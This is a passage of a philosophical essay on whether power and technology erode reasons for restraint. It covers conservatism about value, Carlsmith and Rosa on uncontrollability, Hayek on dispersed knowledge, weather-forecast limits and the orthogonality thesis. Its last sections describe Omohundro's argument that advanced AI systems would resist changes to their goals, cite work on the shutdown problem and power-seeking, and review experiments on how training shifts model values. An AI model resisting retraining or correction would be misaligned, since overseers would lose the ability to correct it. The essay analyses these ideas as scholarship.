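Other philosophers doubt that Cohen has found anything new. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that many of his examples can be explained by counting an object's history as part of its value. A new college could have better libraries than All Souls, but it could not have been founded in 1438. On that view, the replacement may be less valuable than it looks, so we need no bias toward existing things to explain these cases. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) agrees that Cohen's examples do not support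 his view over more ordinary theories of value, but offers another that may, in which two histories mirror each other.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a psychological explanation of the bias. People become attached to the things in their lives, and losing them hurts. This explains the teddy bear case well, but it implies that people would have less reason to preserve something if technology could painlessly remove their attachment to it. Someone who finds that prospect disturbing probably agrees with Cohen that the thing itself matters, as well as the pain of losing it.

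The argument could also apply to human beings, who exist and have many valuable features. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) develop it into an objection to enhancement that they consider better in several ways than existing ones. They conclude that it does not justify a sweeping objection, and that it may even support enhancements that preserve what is valuable in people. A drug that kept an old woman's memory intact might be an example. They allow that it may limit how people should pursue enhancement. *Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement* agrees that Cohen's conservatism is not enough by itself, and would strengthen it with a reasonable partiality for humanity, perhaps like what people feel for their own families.

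### Enjoying what one does not control

Carlsmith argues that many of the things people value depend on limits to their control, against the view that people show restraint only because they are unable to take more. Surfers want a wave that they did not make, and dancers want a partner who does not just copy them. A conversation would be dull if one person decided what both sides said. He retells an old story in which God, who at first controlled everything, created free beings because there could be no love without them. Carlsmith has doubts about the theology, since God might have made people both free and good, but he finds it interesting that someone with complete control might want less.

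If this is right, power can create a reason for restraint. Weak people don't have to choose to leave things uncontrolled, because the weather and their neighbours are already beyond their control. But a man who could design his lover would have to choose not to if he wanted a lover he did not control. This may be why Carlsmith suspects that people with the power transhumanists hope for would need these virtues more than we do. He wonders whether people in a wise future might sometimes let the rain fall, as Ogion does, for reasons other than ignorance.

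Carlsmith illustrates the balance he has in mind with a gardener, who plants, weeds and fertilises, but then lets things grow and enjoys what comes up. This is a modest kind of restraint, since the gardener still intervenes. Carlsmith also thinks a utopia could be far better than the present even if some of these pleasures were lost, and his best guess is that much of the value of the future lies in radical change.

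The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa makes a stronger claim in *The Uncontrollability of the World*. He uses "resonance" to mean an experience in which something touches a person and the person responds. According to *Control Everything* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, he holds that things must be "semi-controllable" to resonate, and that they stop resonating when people control them completely. They must also seem to have a voice or force of their own, so chance alone is not enough. In an article for Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, Rosa adds that resonance requires difference and sometimes opposition. In a completely harmonious world, he argues, people could not make out anyone else's voice and so could not develop their own.

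Rosa's best-known example is a child looking out of the window at the first snow of winter. Christianity Today retells it with parents in Pasadena who fire snow cannons outside the house in July, which would not be the same. But artificial snow in a Californian summer is a poor substitute for several reasons other than control. If the parents secretly used a machine to produce a perfect snowfall on a December night, the child would probably be just as delighted, though the parents might be less so. At most, then, the example shows that people are unmoved by what they control or know that somebody else controls.

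Even that seems too strong. A woman who puts on her favourite record has chosen the song, the time and the volume, and it may still make her cry. Rosa can accept this, because he says people can control things without being able to control their experience of them. He also accepts that people can create conditions in which something is likely to move them. His argument therefore applies best to control over one's own reactions. If the woman could turn a dial and feel moved by anything, even the hum of a refrigerator, she would have the feeling without responding to the music. Transhumanists also hope to control their own moods.

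### Attunement

Carlsmith's idea of attunement is close to resonance, but he is more interested in what people learn from it. *On attunement* (2024) describes it as "a kind of meaning-laden receptivity to the world". In one of his examples, the novelist Zadie Smith hated Joni Mitchell's music for years. One day she heard it in the car, then visited the ruins of Tintern Abbey and found herself humming. The songs now make her cry. She had noticed something in them that she previously could not hear, though she had learned no new fact about them.

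Carlsmith thinks people learn much of what matters to them in this way. This complicates the idea that the reason for restraint is ignorance. A logger may know a redwood's age, height and place in the ecosystem and still not appreciate what he is about to destroy. Likewise, a civilisation could have excellent forecasts and effective tools but a poor sense of what was worth doing with them.

It is hard to say which experiences deserve this trust. One reader objected that heroin and brainwashing also change what people care about, and that we seem to reserve the word "attunement" for changes we approve of. Being stung changes how someone sees wasp nests, but nobody calls that attunement. Carlsmith says he trusts certain experiences because they seem deeper and have a more lasting effect on how he lives. He does not go by strength of feeling alone, since hunger and lust are often stronger. His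 account may accurately describe how he forms his values, but a convert to a cruel religion could give the same one.

Attunement also does not always lead to restraint. When Hirou, in Yudkowsky's story, finally grasps what he ignored when he rode past the beggar, he has learned no new fact either, and he then helps the Lord of Dark take control of everything. If attunement is a way of knowing what is good, lacking it is a kind of ignorance, which gives people a reason to hold back, but only until they gain it. A fully attuned agent might let the rain fall or might intervene to stop the plague.

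### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which people have built superintelligence safely and used it well, machines do all the necessary work, and people can change human nature as they please. He asks what would be left for anyone to do. Carlsmith fears that people might lose the pleasure of meeting something they do not control, while Bostrom worries that they might lose the point of making an effort.

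His answers mostly involve finding new purposes. The Independent describes five "rings of defence" against futility. One is to enhance people's minds so that they appreciate natural beauty or quantum physics more deeply. Another is to rely on purposes that come from relationships, such as making a present by hand for someone you love, since a present made by a machine might be better but would not come from you. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes a similar "gift of purpose", in which a friend needs you in particular to do something.

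People can also adopt artificial purposes, such as climbing Everest. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the inhabitants of a solved world could ask tiny robots to teleport them to the summit. But climbers can already hire a helicopter, and they don't, because that would be cheating. Restraint is part of the climber's aim, because climbing the mountain the way she wants to means declining the easier methods.

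This kind of restraint is compatible with a great deal of control. The climber could have had the mountain built to her design, and could order the robots to rescue her if she fell. Bostrom doesn't want to leave nature as it is, either. *Book review*, on the website GreaterWrong, quotes a footnote in which he imagines an advanced civilisation coming to Earth and insisting on preserving its "natural splendor". The visitors are especially anxious to protect the predators, by which they mean psychopaths and the like. Carlsmith can respect a redwood without admiring the way lions feed, but Bostrom's joke is a fair warning to anyone who thinks that whatever already exists deserves to continue.

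### Whether restraint can be a goal

Even if wildness and surprise are valuable, a powerful agent can pursue them without giving up any power. Suppose a woman with complete control of the galaxy agrees with these writers. She sets aside a thousand planets for forests, keeps All Souls exactly as it is, and arranges for her subjects to meet plenty of things that they do not control. Her restraint is then one of the ways she uses her control. She may even want more power, to stop her neighbours from cutting down their own forests. Kahane made a related point when he said that protecting the unbidden is itself a form of mastery.

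The objection is strong against Cohen's view as he seems to have meant it. Bader reads him as treating existing value as something to promote, and Cohen says that his conservatism can require people to preserve a thing, not just to refrain from destroying it. Carlsmith notes that this kind of conservation takes a lot of active effort. For example, armed men guard the last northern white rhinos. Cohen's view therefore gives the ruler a reason not to replace certain things, even if she knows exactly what she is doing, but also a reason to keep enough power to protect them.

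The objection is weaker against the pleasure of what one does not control, because some goals require giving up control. Rosa points out that nobody can fall asleep by trying harder. A person can darken the room and lie down, but must then stop trying. Similarly, if the ruler wants a friend who might really refuse her, she may have to destroy her means of altering the friend's mind, not just leave them unused. Prospero, whom Carlsmith quotes, breaks his staff and drowns his book at the end of *The Tempest* so that he cannot change his mind.

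A goal of this kind can limit power, but only as much as the goal requires. The ruler could give up control over one friend and keep control over the rest of the galaxy. If she wants only the *feeling* of meeting something independent, she need not give up any control, because she could design the thing and then erase her memory of doing so. If she does not enjoy surprises, or changes her psychology so that she no longer needs them, the reason does not apply to her. The same is true of Rosa's argument, which depends on how human beings happen to respond to the world. Technology might remove the need for something beyond one's control by changing human psychology, but not by curing ignorance or weakness, because the need is not a form of either.

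Respect works differently if, as Bader suggests, it is a response to a thing's status. Suppose the ruler can save five ancient redwoods by felling one. If her goal is for as many redwoods as possible to survive, she should fell it. But if the tree has a status that she must respect, she may have to leave it standing and lose the others, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. Respect would then limit how she pursues her goals, even if she knew everything and meant well. Making forests one of those goals would not remove the limit.

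This is the only account here that escapes the objection completely, and it is also the hardest to justify. It limits what the ruler may do to a redwood, but not how much power she may have, and it has to bind her even if she feels nothing when she looks at one. Someone who reread Carlsmith's essay after about a year suggested that Carlsmith was describing companionate love, the affection most people have for their families, which in some people extends to trees or the whole universe. This reader thought he probably could not feel it, did not share the values that came with it, and doubted that he needed them to achieve his own goals.

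Another reader replied that he should be more respectful anyway, because people who respect what they do not understand are less likely to cause disasters and are easier to trust. But this reader admitted that the argument is much weaker for a single actor in a universe with no other minds. It depends on ignorance and the need to cooperate, so it would not apply to a ruler who had no more to learn and needed nobody's help. To restrain her, Carlsmith would have to show that the redwood has a claim on people who do not love it, and he does not say that he can. It is much easier to show that her subjects have such a claim, since they have plans of their own and can tell her to stop.

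## Whether technology can remove the ignorance that matters

Step 2 of the short argument for ending restraint assumes that technology will bring real people close to the position of the ruler of the galaxy, who knew everything. Apart from ignorance of what is good, there are several reasons people can fail to foresee the consequences of an act. A planner may lack data. He may be dealing with a system like the weather, in which tiny errors grow into large ones. The facts he needs may be scattered among millions of people, or the people he is trying to influence may be learning about him. Better technology helps a great deal with missing data, but much less with rivals who are learning about the planner.

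### Missing data

A scanner lets a doctor see inside a patient, and sonar lets a captain measure the depth of a channel. Not all ignorance can be removed with better instruments, but technology has removed so much of it this way that it is easy to assume the rest can be too.

To find a danger with better instruments, people have to know what to look for. In 1930 the engineer Thomas Midgley introduced chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, to replace the poisonous and flammable gases then common in refrigerators. He demonstrated the new gas's safety to an audience of chemists by inhaling some and using it to blow out a candle. More than forty years later, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. CFCs are chemically stable, which made them harmless in a kitchen but also let them reach the stratosphere intact. Midgley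 had checked for the dangers he could think of, and more accurate instruments would not have helped him, because he had no reason to point them at the stratosphere.

A machine with enough knowledge of chemistry and the ability to trace a new substance everywhere it might go would probably have caught the problem. Biologists can similarly use Bostrom and Sandberg's question about why people have not already evolved a trait to work out where a hidden drawback may be. So this kind of ignorance shrinks as knowledge grows, although nobody can be sure that a list of possible side effects is complete.

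### Systems that magnify small errors

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If a meteorologist measures today's weather a thousand times more accurately, her forecast will take about 20 days longer to become as bad as the old one, because the error must first double about ten more times (2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024). A second thousandfold improvement gains her only another 20 days. To gain a whole year, she would need measurements about 10<sup>55</sup> times as accurate. The time gained equals the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the improvement, so accuracy has to improve exponentially for forecasts to lengthen at a steady rate.

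The result also depends heavily on how long errors take to double. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 report that found a doubling time of five days. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* gives two to three days for the model that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1969. In a recent AI model, the differences between a forecast and slightly altered copies of it double in about a day. A thousandfold improvement in measurement would extend forecasts by 50 days at the slowest of these rates and by ten at the fastest.

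Lorenz raised a worse possibility, which scientists sometimes call the real butterfly effect. Small eddies change faster than large storms, so an error that affects only small eddies may double very quickly. Each improvement in measurement would then leave errors in smaller, faster-changing eddies, and would extend the forecast by less than the improvement before it. If the first halving of the error added two days, the second one day, the third half a day and so on, the total gain could never exceed four days, however good the instruments became. Vonich and Hakim cite one estimate that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days.

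Vonich and Hakim challenged this limit with GraphCast, a forecasting model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. They took 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, and began each forecast from a standard reconstruction of the weather at that moment. Because they already knew what weather had followed, they could calculate how to alter the starting values to bring the forecast closer to it. They repeated this adjustment many times, first for two-day forecasts and then for longer ones. The error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and continued to 32 days. Those forecasts remained useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill until day 33.

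Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting values required knowing the next month's weather. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such values exist. These values differ from the originals by about as much as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, so forecasters could conceivably find them with better observations. The model divides the world into squares of one degree, roughly 100 kilometres across at the equator, so the result applies to large weather patterns and not to thunderstorms.

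The adjustments may also have made up for faults in GraphCast, so the better forecasts do not prove that the altered starting values were more accurate. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same values to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 per cent, on day four, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast on the same day.

In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting values alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts about as much. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting values only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. On their own, the starting values that passed this check reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for values that did not have to pass it. Vonich and Hakim now say they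 cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting (adjustments that suit only one particular stretch of weather) begins, and they are less certain that the 30-day result reveals anything about the atmosphere's own limit. The original study had some protection against overfitting, because they could adjust only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as they were trying to match. But neighbouring weather readings are so alike that this protection is weaker than the figure suggests.

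AI models may also be poor evidence about the limit because they forecast well without showing the butterfly effect. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to run backwards. One could reconstruct the weather of the previous 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the same design running forwards. Such a reconstruction should be practically impossible, much as nobody can tell from a cup of white coffee where the milk went in. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the oddity to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that advances one hour at a time, errors grow more as physicists expect, but forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), four recent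 models that give probabilities also fail to capture the rapid early growth of very small errors.

Forecasters can therefore do better on large patterns by leaving out small ones, which is a real but limited gain in knowledge. AI weather models excel at forecasts of up to 15 days, but when Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine of them for a simulated year in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, the models often became unstable. For longer forecasts, Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, recommend predicting only the slowly changing parts of the weather. Their system matched the leading European physics-based forecasts overall and beat them on several measures in weeks five and six. A forecast that the fifth week will be wetter than usual may help a farmer, but a couple planning an outdoor wedding that week would need more detail.

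It is less clear how much this matters for restraint. Le Guin's wizards would not move a pebble until they knew what would follow. But if the atmosphere magnifies every disturbance, moving the pebble will eventually change the date of some storm, and so will leaving it and walking on. Nobody can tell which would be better, so this kind of ignorance is not a reason to leave the pebble alone. It is a reason for restraint only when an act makes bad outcomes more likely or more severe.

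People can also control things that they cannot predict for long. A cyclist cannot predict exactly where her front wheel will point in a minute, but she stays upright by correcting each wobble as it begins. The same method works for any system that people can watch closely and correct faster than its errors grow. It does not work for irreversible acts, for which a forecast that fails after two weeks is a serious handicap.

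### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) answered economists who believed that a central board could run an economy efficiently. He thought that a planner could have the best science available and still lack most of the facts he needed, because much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper earns his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing of opportunities that will soon be gone. The board cannot get this knowledge from statistics, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that the board would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

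The man on the spot also has to fit his decisions to events elsewhere, and Hayek argues that the price system lets him do so. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a valuable new use for it. Either way, the price rises and tin users economise, without needing to know which has happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Tens of thousands of people do roughly the right thing, although perhaps only a handful know the cause.

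Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), applied the argument to complex systems more generally. In his example, somebody who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment of a ball game could probably predict the result. Nobody can find this out, so a spectator who knows the rules can make only what Hayek called "pattern predictions", about the kind of thing that will happen. He did not think faster computers would make much difference, because the difficulty was collecting the facts, and computers could easily do the calculations after that.

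Hayek advised people who want to improve society to act like a gardener, who provides good conditions for growth, and not like a craftsman, who shapes every detail. Carlsmith recommends gardening too, partly because the gardener enjoys what comes up. Hayek's gardener holds back because he does not know enough, so his reason for restraint depends on his ignorance. Hayek would have denied that this makes the reason temporary, since he called the limits to our knowledge of society "insuperable".

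In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes what can happen when planners act on their own summary of a complicated place. His example is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials wanted a steady income from timber. They worked out how much wood a standard tree would yield, and foresters gradually replaced the old mixed forests with straight rows of a single species, usually Norway spruce, all the same age. The first crop did very well, and other countries copied the method. The second crop often did much worse, but spruces mature so slowly that the problem became clear only after about a century. The first trees had depended on soil that the old forest had built up, and by clearing away undergrowth and dead wood, the foresters had removed much of what kept that soil fertile. Villagers also lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants,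 none of which the officials had included in their accounts.

This case supports Hayek only in part. The villagers did not understand soil chemistry either, and a modern ecologist could measure much of what the foresters missed, so some of the foresters' ignorance came from a lack of data. The villagers did know how they used the forest, but the officials had little interest in that. Scott also thinks large companies simplify the world in the same way whenever that is profitable.

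The foresters' power made their ignorance harder to notice. By replanting the land, they made the forest resemble the figures in their tables. The tables then became more accurate, while the things they left out disappeared from the forest.

### Whether AI answers Hayek

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's argument because it can turn local knowledge into something head office can copy. A shopkeeper may once have known best which goods were in surplus and which customer loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's central analysts can now learn such things from detailed sales records. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that AI can learn skills that workers cannot put into words, by studying transcripts and recordings of their eye movements, and can find patterns that no human could list. It also lets head office process far more information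 than any human manager could take in.

They set out the argument in a model of a business with a head office and two local managers, who might each run a café. Owning the café gives a manager more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could still profit from that knowledge if she fell out with head office. As long as her knowledge cannot be transferred, the café is useless to head office without her, and in the model it is better for her to own it. Once AI can transfer the knowledge, the benefits of coordination may matter more. In the model, it is certain to be better for head office to own both cafés if coordinating them multiplies the return on investment by more than 1 + 3α, where α is the fraction of the return that a manager could get without head office. If α is one fifth, the threshold is 1.6.

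The model can be used to work out what follows if local knowledge becomes transferable, but not to predict how much of it will. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. They also discuss conditions that could still favour decentralisation. Walmart is an imperfect example of central planning because it can look up prices that its suppliers, customers and competitors have helped to set, whereas a planner in charge of the whole economy would have no such prices.

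Some economists make a more basic reply: much of the knowledge does not exist until people act. In Project Syndicate's *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, Daron Acemoglu reads Hayek as concerned with the creation of information as much as its use. He takes this to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with the true nature of dispersed information. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, in the newsletter Knowledge Problem, likewise distinguishes knowledge from information and treats market outcomes as a consequence of people's choices and actions. The economist James Buchanan went furthest. In a short 1982 note, he argued that people do not have a complete set of preferences for a planner to discover, because they form their preferences partly by choosing. He concluded that even an omniscient designer could not know the result in advance unless people lacked free will.

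Suppose nobody in a small town has ever tasted Ethiopian food. The local shops have no record of anyone buying it, and residents could not say in a survey how often they would eat it. Somebody finds out by opening a restaurant. But an AI that had studied a thousand similar towns might make a good guess, just as a man's friends can often predict what he will order. Buchanan's claim about omniscience therefore seems too strong, unless free choices are unpredictable even in principle. The reply is more convincing about things that are new everywhere, because there are no similar towns to study. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are probably right about the surplus stock and the peppermint ice cream, which somebody already knows about.

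### People who are also learning

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, made a more general argument about new knowledge in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which opposed the idea that history follows laws from which people can predict its course. He observed that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, but nobody can predict by scientific methods what they themselves will only discover later. Anyone who had predicted the theory of relativity in full in 1890 would already have discovered it. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least as far as it depends on future discoveries. Popper thought the same was true of calculating machines, and of whole societies of people or machines that make predictions together. A machine calculating its own future results would produce them too late for them to count as predictions.

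People can still predict a good deal. In 1961 an engineer could be fairly confident that somebody would land on the Moon within a few decades, without knowing how they would do it. Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under given conditions. A teacher can predict which theorem her pupil will prove next week because she already knows the proof. A being far ahead of humanity might foresee all our discoveries in the same way, but it could not foresee its own. Technological progress may even shorten the period that people can foresee, if it makes important discoveries more frequent.

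Predicting other people is especially hard when they would rather be unpredictable. Suppose a football club uses a computer to study a striker's old penalties and finds that he shoots to the left 70 per cent of the time. The goalkeeper can then dive that way every time and be right 70 per cent of the time. But if the striker's club buys the same computer, the club will find the habit too and can tell him to choose his side at random. If he does, the goalkeeper will be right only half the time. Both clubs now know more about penalties, but the goalkeeper predicts the striker less well than when only his own club had a computer.

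A more powerful computer would not help him. If each side tries to predict the other by simulating it, each simulation has to include the other side's simulation, which includes the first side's again, and so on. A storm is easier to predict in one respect, because forecasts do not affect its path.

Rivals sometimes become more predictable as they improve. A game of noughts and crosses between beginners can end in a win or a draw, but two good players will always draw. Countries that want to avoid a war can admit each other's inspectors, and better sensors may make the inspections more reliable. Improvement is therefore most likely to make rivals predictable when neither gains from surprising the other. In an arms race, the side that develops a new weapon usually has a lot to gain from surprise.

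### What someone would have to know

Few acts require complete knowledge, and how much they require depends on what could go wrong and whether anyone could fix it. McMahan's proposal to replace carnivorous animals with herbivorous ones would require a lot. Anyone carrying it out would need data on what each species eats and how fast it breeds. They would have to be confident that the effects of small errors in those data would not grow faster than rangers could correct them. They would need to consult farmers and herders, who may know things about the land that ecologists have not recorded. They would also need some idea of what other governments would do with a technique for altering the genes of a wild species, which even the reliable ecological forecasts McMahan hopes for would not provide.

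A domain is tame when nothing in it learns about the planner or tries to defeat his plan. People can sometimes know nearly everything they need to know about a tame domain, but that knowledge may be a poor guide once other powerful agents take an interest. Smallpox was close to being tame. The virus infected only humans, its victims were easy to recognise, and doctors had a good vaccine. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated, and countries stopped vaccinating against it. According to Ken Alibek, once a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, his government saw a military opportunity in the declining number of people with immunity and produced the virus in large quantities. Eradicating smallpox was still one of the best things anyone has ever done. But doctors could not work out from their knowledge of how the virus spread what a hostile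 government would do with it afterwards.

An agent could escape this kind of ignorance by becoming so much more capable than everyone else that their reactions hardly matter. We can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without predicting the beginner's next move. For an agent with that sort of advantage, the whole world might be a tame domain. But two agents cannot both have that advantage over each other, and a technology that improved them equally would leave each with a rival as clever as itself. So even if technology could remove nearly all of a single ruler's ignorance, it might not do the same for many people who had the same tools.

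## Whether values would stay good as abilities grow

Suppose a ruler could foresee nearly all the effects of her actions and had so great a lead that nobody else's reactions mattered. She might still do terrible things with that knowledge. People who expect her to rule well may be assuming that knowledge would make her good, that she had good aims to begin with, or that her aims would stay the same as her abilities grew. These assumptions are separate, since she could start out kind and become cruel as she changed, or keep cruel aims she had from the start.

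### Whether knowledge makes an agent good

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the "orthogonality thesis". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Greater intelligence would help it count, but would not make it question whether counting sand was worthwhile. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it leaves open how likely anyone is to build such an AI.

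Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A cook who learns that lobsters feel pain may change the way she kills them, but only because she already minds causing pain. Bostrom's thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate people by themselves. An agent could still have a stronger desire that overrode those beliefs, or be highly intelligent without ever forming them.

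Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit calls this preference irrational. But the man could still be very good at arranging for all his dental work to happen on Tuesdays, and Bostrom's argument requires only this kind of skill at achieving goals.

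Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that if understanding such truths makes an agent want to act on them, they would rule out a large share of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom allows. For example, a sufficiently intelligent sand counter would realise that clearing villages off the island to get at the sand was wrong, and would stop. Bostrom answers that the machine might be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty people need to grasp moral truths.

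This answers whether a clever machine could be dangerous, but it is less helpful on the question of ignorance. If there are moral truths, an agent that cannot grasp them is ignorant of something important, and a realist can consistently hold that an agent with no ignorance at all would be good. But he cannot infer from better telescopes and faster computers that technology will produce such an agent. As *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* summarises Carlsmith's doubts, the most popular kind of realism places moral truths outside nature, where people can only guess at them using intuitions that nature gave them. A more ambitious kind says that reason puts people in touch with the moral truth, but this contact would have to be reliable enough to make all sufficiently intelligent agents agree, which Carlsmith finds implausible.

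Carlsmith also quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of why learning might improve an agent's beliefs without improving its aims. When an agent has a false belief, its predictions fail and reality "hits back". For example, an engineer who overestimates the strength of steel may see her bridge fall down. But a general who conquers a neighbouring country gets no evidence from his success that he was wrong to invade.

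Learning more facts settles some moral disagreements, since people often disagree about what is good only because they disagree about what will happen. Other disagreements would probably remain. Carlsmith has friends whose ethics would allow people to spend eternity in machines that gave them wonderful experiences of an unreal world. Yudkowsky thinks such a future would have lost almost everything of value. Both sides could learn everything about the machines and the brains inside them without changing their minds.

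Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* gives some support to John Harris's view that moral enhancement must largely consist of better thinking. They argue that improving a mind means more than filling it with knowledge. They imagine a man called Derek who memorises sports statistics until his relationships suffer and he can no longer make sensible everyday decisions. Derek lacks wisdom, which includes knowing how to live well. Because wisdom is a moral good as well as an intellectual one, they conclude that anyone who aims to improve minds is already aiming at some moral improvement. This is a sensible account of what people should want from cognitive enhancement, but it does not show that they will get it. A drug that strengthened only memory would fall short of this standard and would still help a terrorist remember how to make nerve gas.

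*Thomson* (2026) reports that researchers greatly changed the values that AI models expressed, with essentially no loss of general capability. This is what one would expect if the orthogonality thesis is true, though the values a model expresses may not be a good guide to what it would do with more power.

### Why an agent might protect its aims

If knowledge doesn't make an agent good, people might still rely on a good agent to stay good. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a reason to expect this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions, the formulas that rank outcomes by how much a system wants them. His later piece, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. If somebody tried to make it want to play draughts as well,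 it would resist, because it judges the change by its current goal, and the change would mean playing less chess.

Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and notes that it covers only final goals. A robot whose final goal was to win at chess would give up its usual opening for a better one. The argument should also apply to good agents. A generous woman would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to the poor, because she cares what would happen to them if she took it.

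There are exceptions, in which an agent changes its goals because its present goals favour the change. Bostrom mentions an agent that gives itself the final goal of keeping its promises, and lets others verify the change, so that they will make deals with it. Another agent might already have the goal of becoming more compassionate. Omohundro adds that, to avoid destruction, a defeated system might accept new goals that kept part of its old ones.

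The argument is weaker for agents without clear goals, such as human beings. Bostrom remarks that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those values are. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved agents have a great variety of separate motives rather than a single utility function. Suppose a woman values both loyalty and fairness, and a treatment would strengthen one but somewhat weaken the other. She cannot decide whether to refuse it by asking which goal she wants to protect.

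In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk* (2009), Omohundro said that a machine with conflicting goals, such as playing chess and playing draughts, would want to decide how much weight to give each. But that decision would itself change the machine's goals, and the old goals may not determine what the weights should be. Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk quoted by Carlsmith, expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle with no clearly separate goal. He thinks their eventual behaviour will depend on how they happen to resolve their inner tensions, and Carlsmith observes that the same seems largely true of humans.

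Two papers find similar gaps in related arguments. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that anyone who predicts that an agent with many goals will protect itself must also say how the agent weighs those goals against one another. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that an agent may not pursue something that would be useful for its goals. For example, hardly anyone writes down their resolutions and rereads them every week, though most people would keep them better if they did.

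### How small changes add up

An agent may want to keep its values but lack the skill to do so. Suppose it goes through 1,000 changes, such as upgrades and moves to new hardware, and a given value has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each one intact. The chance that it survives all of them is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. Raising that to 99 per cent would require a chance of about 99.999 per cent at each change.

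This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. If the agent checked itself against a record after every change and corrected nine errors out of ten, the figure would rise from 37 to about 90 per cent. Computers copy ordinary files far more reliably than that. But a value also depends on how the agent interprets it. The instruction "be kind" could survive word for word for a million years while the agent's idea of kindness slowly changed, and the agent would use its latest idea to check for errors.

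### Whether trained models keep their values

Recent experiments on language models show that later training can easily change what a model learned in earlier training. These experiments do not test Omohundro's argument, because the researchers chose every change without any input from the models.

Developers usually train a model first to imitate sample answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then to favour answers that people prefer. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small models through both stages. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points in its training, and had another model, GPT-4o, judge whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning shaped the models' positions quickly. When a small Llama model learned from real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral answer about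 immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training.

Preference training on popular datasets then changed much less. In one comparison of three methods, no position on abortion moved by more than 13 points. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which seems too strong, since one of the methods raised support on climate change by 27 points. They found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differed mainly in style, so they wrote a new set of 9,453 prompts with pairs of answers that took opposite sides. With the new data, one method, DPO, shifted the models' positions considerably. Another, PPO, which penalises a model for moving far from where it started, changed support for immigration by 2 points at most. The models' stability therefore seems to have come from the data and the method rather than from anything like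 conviction.

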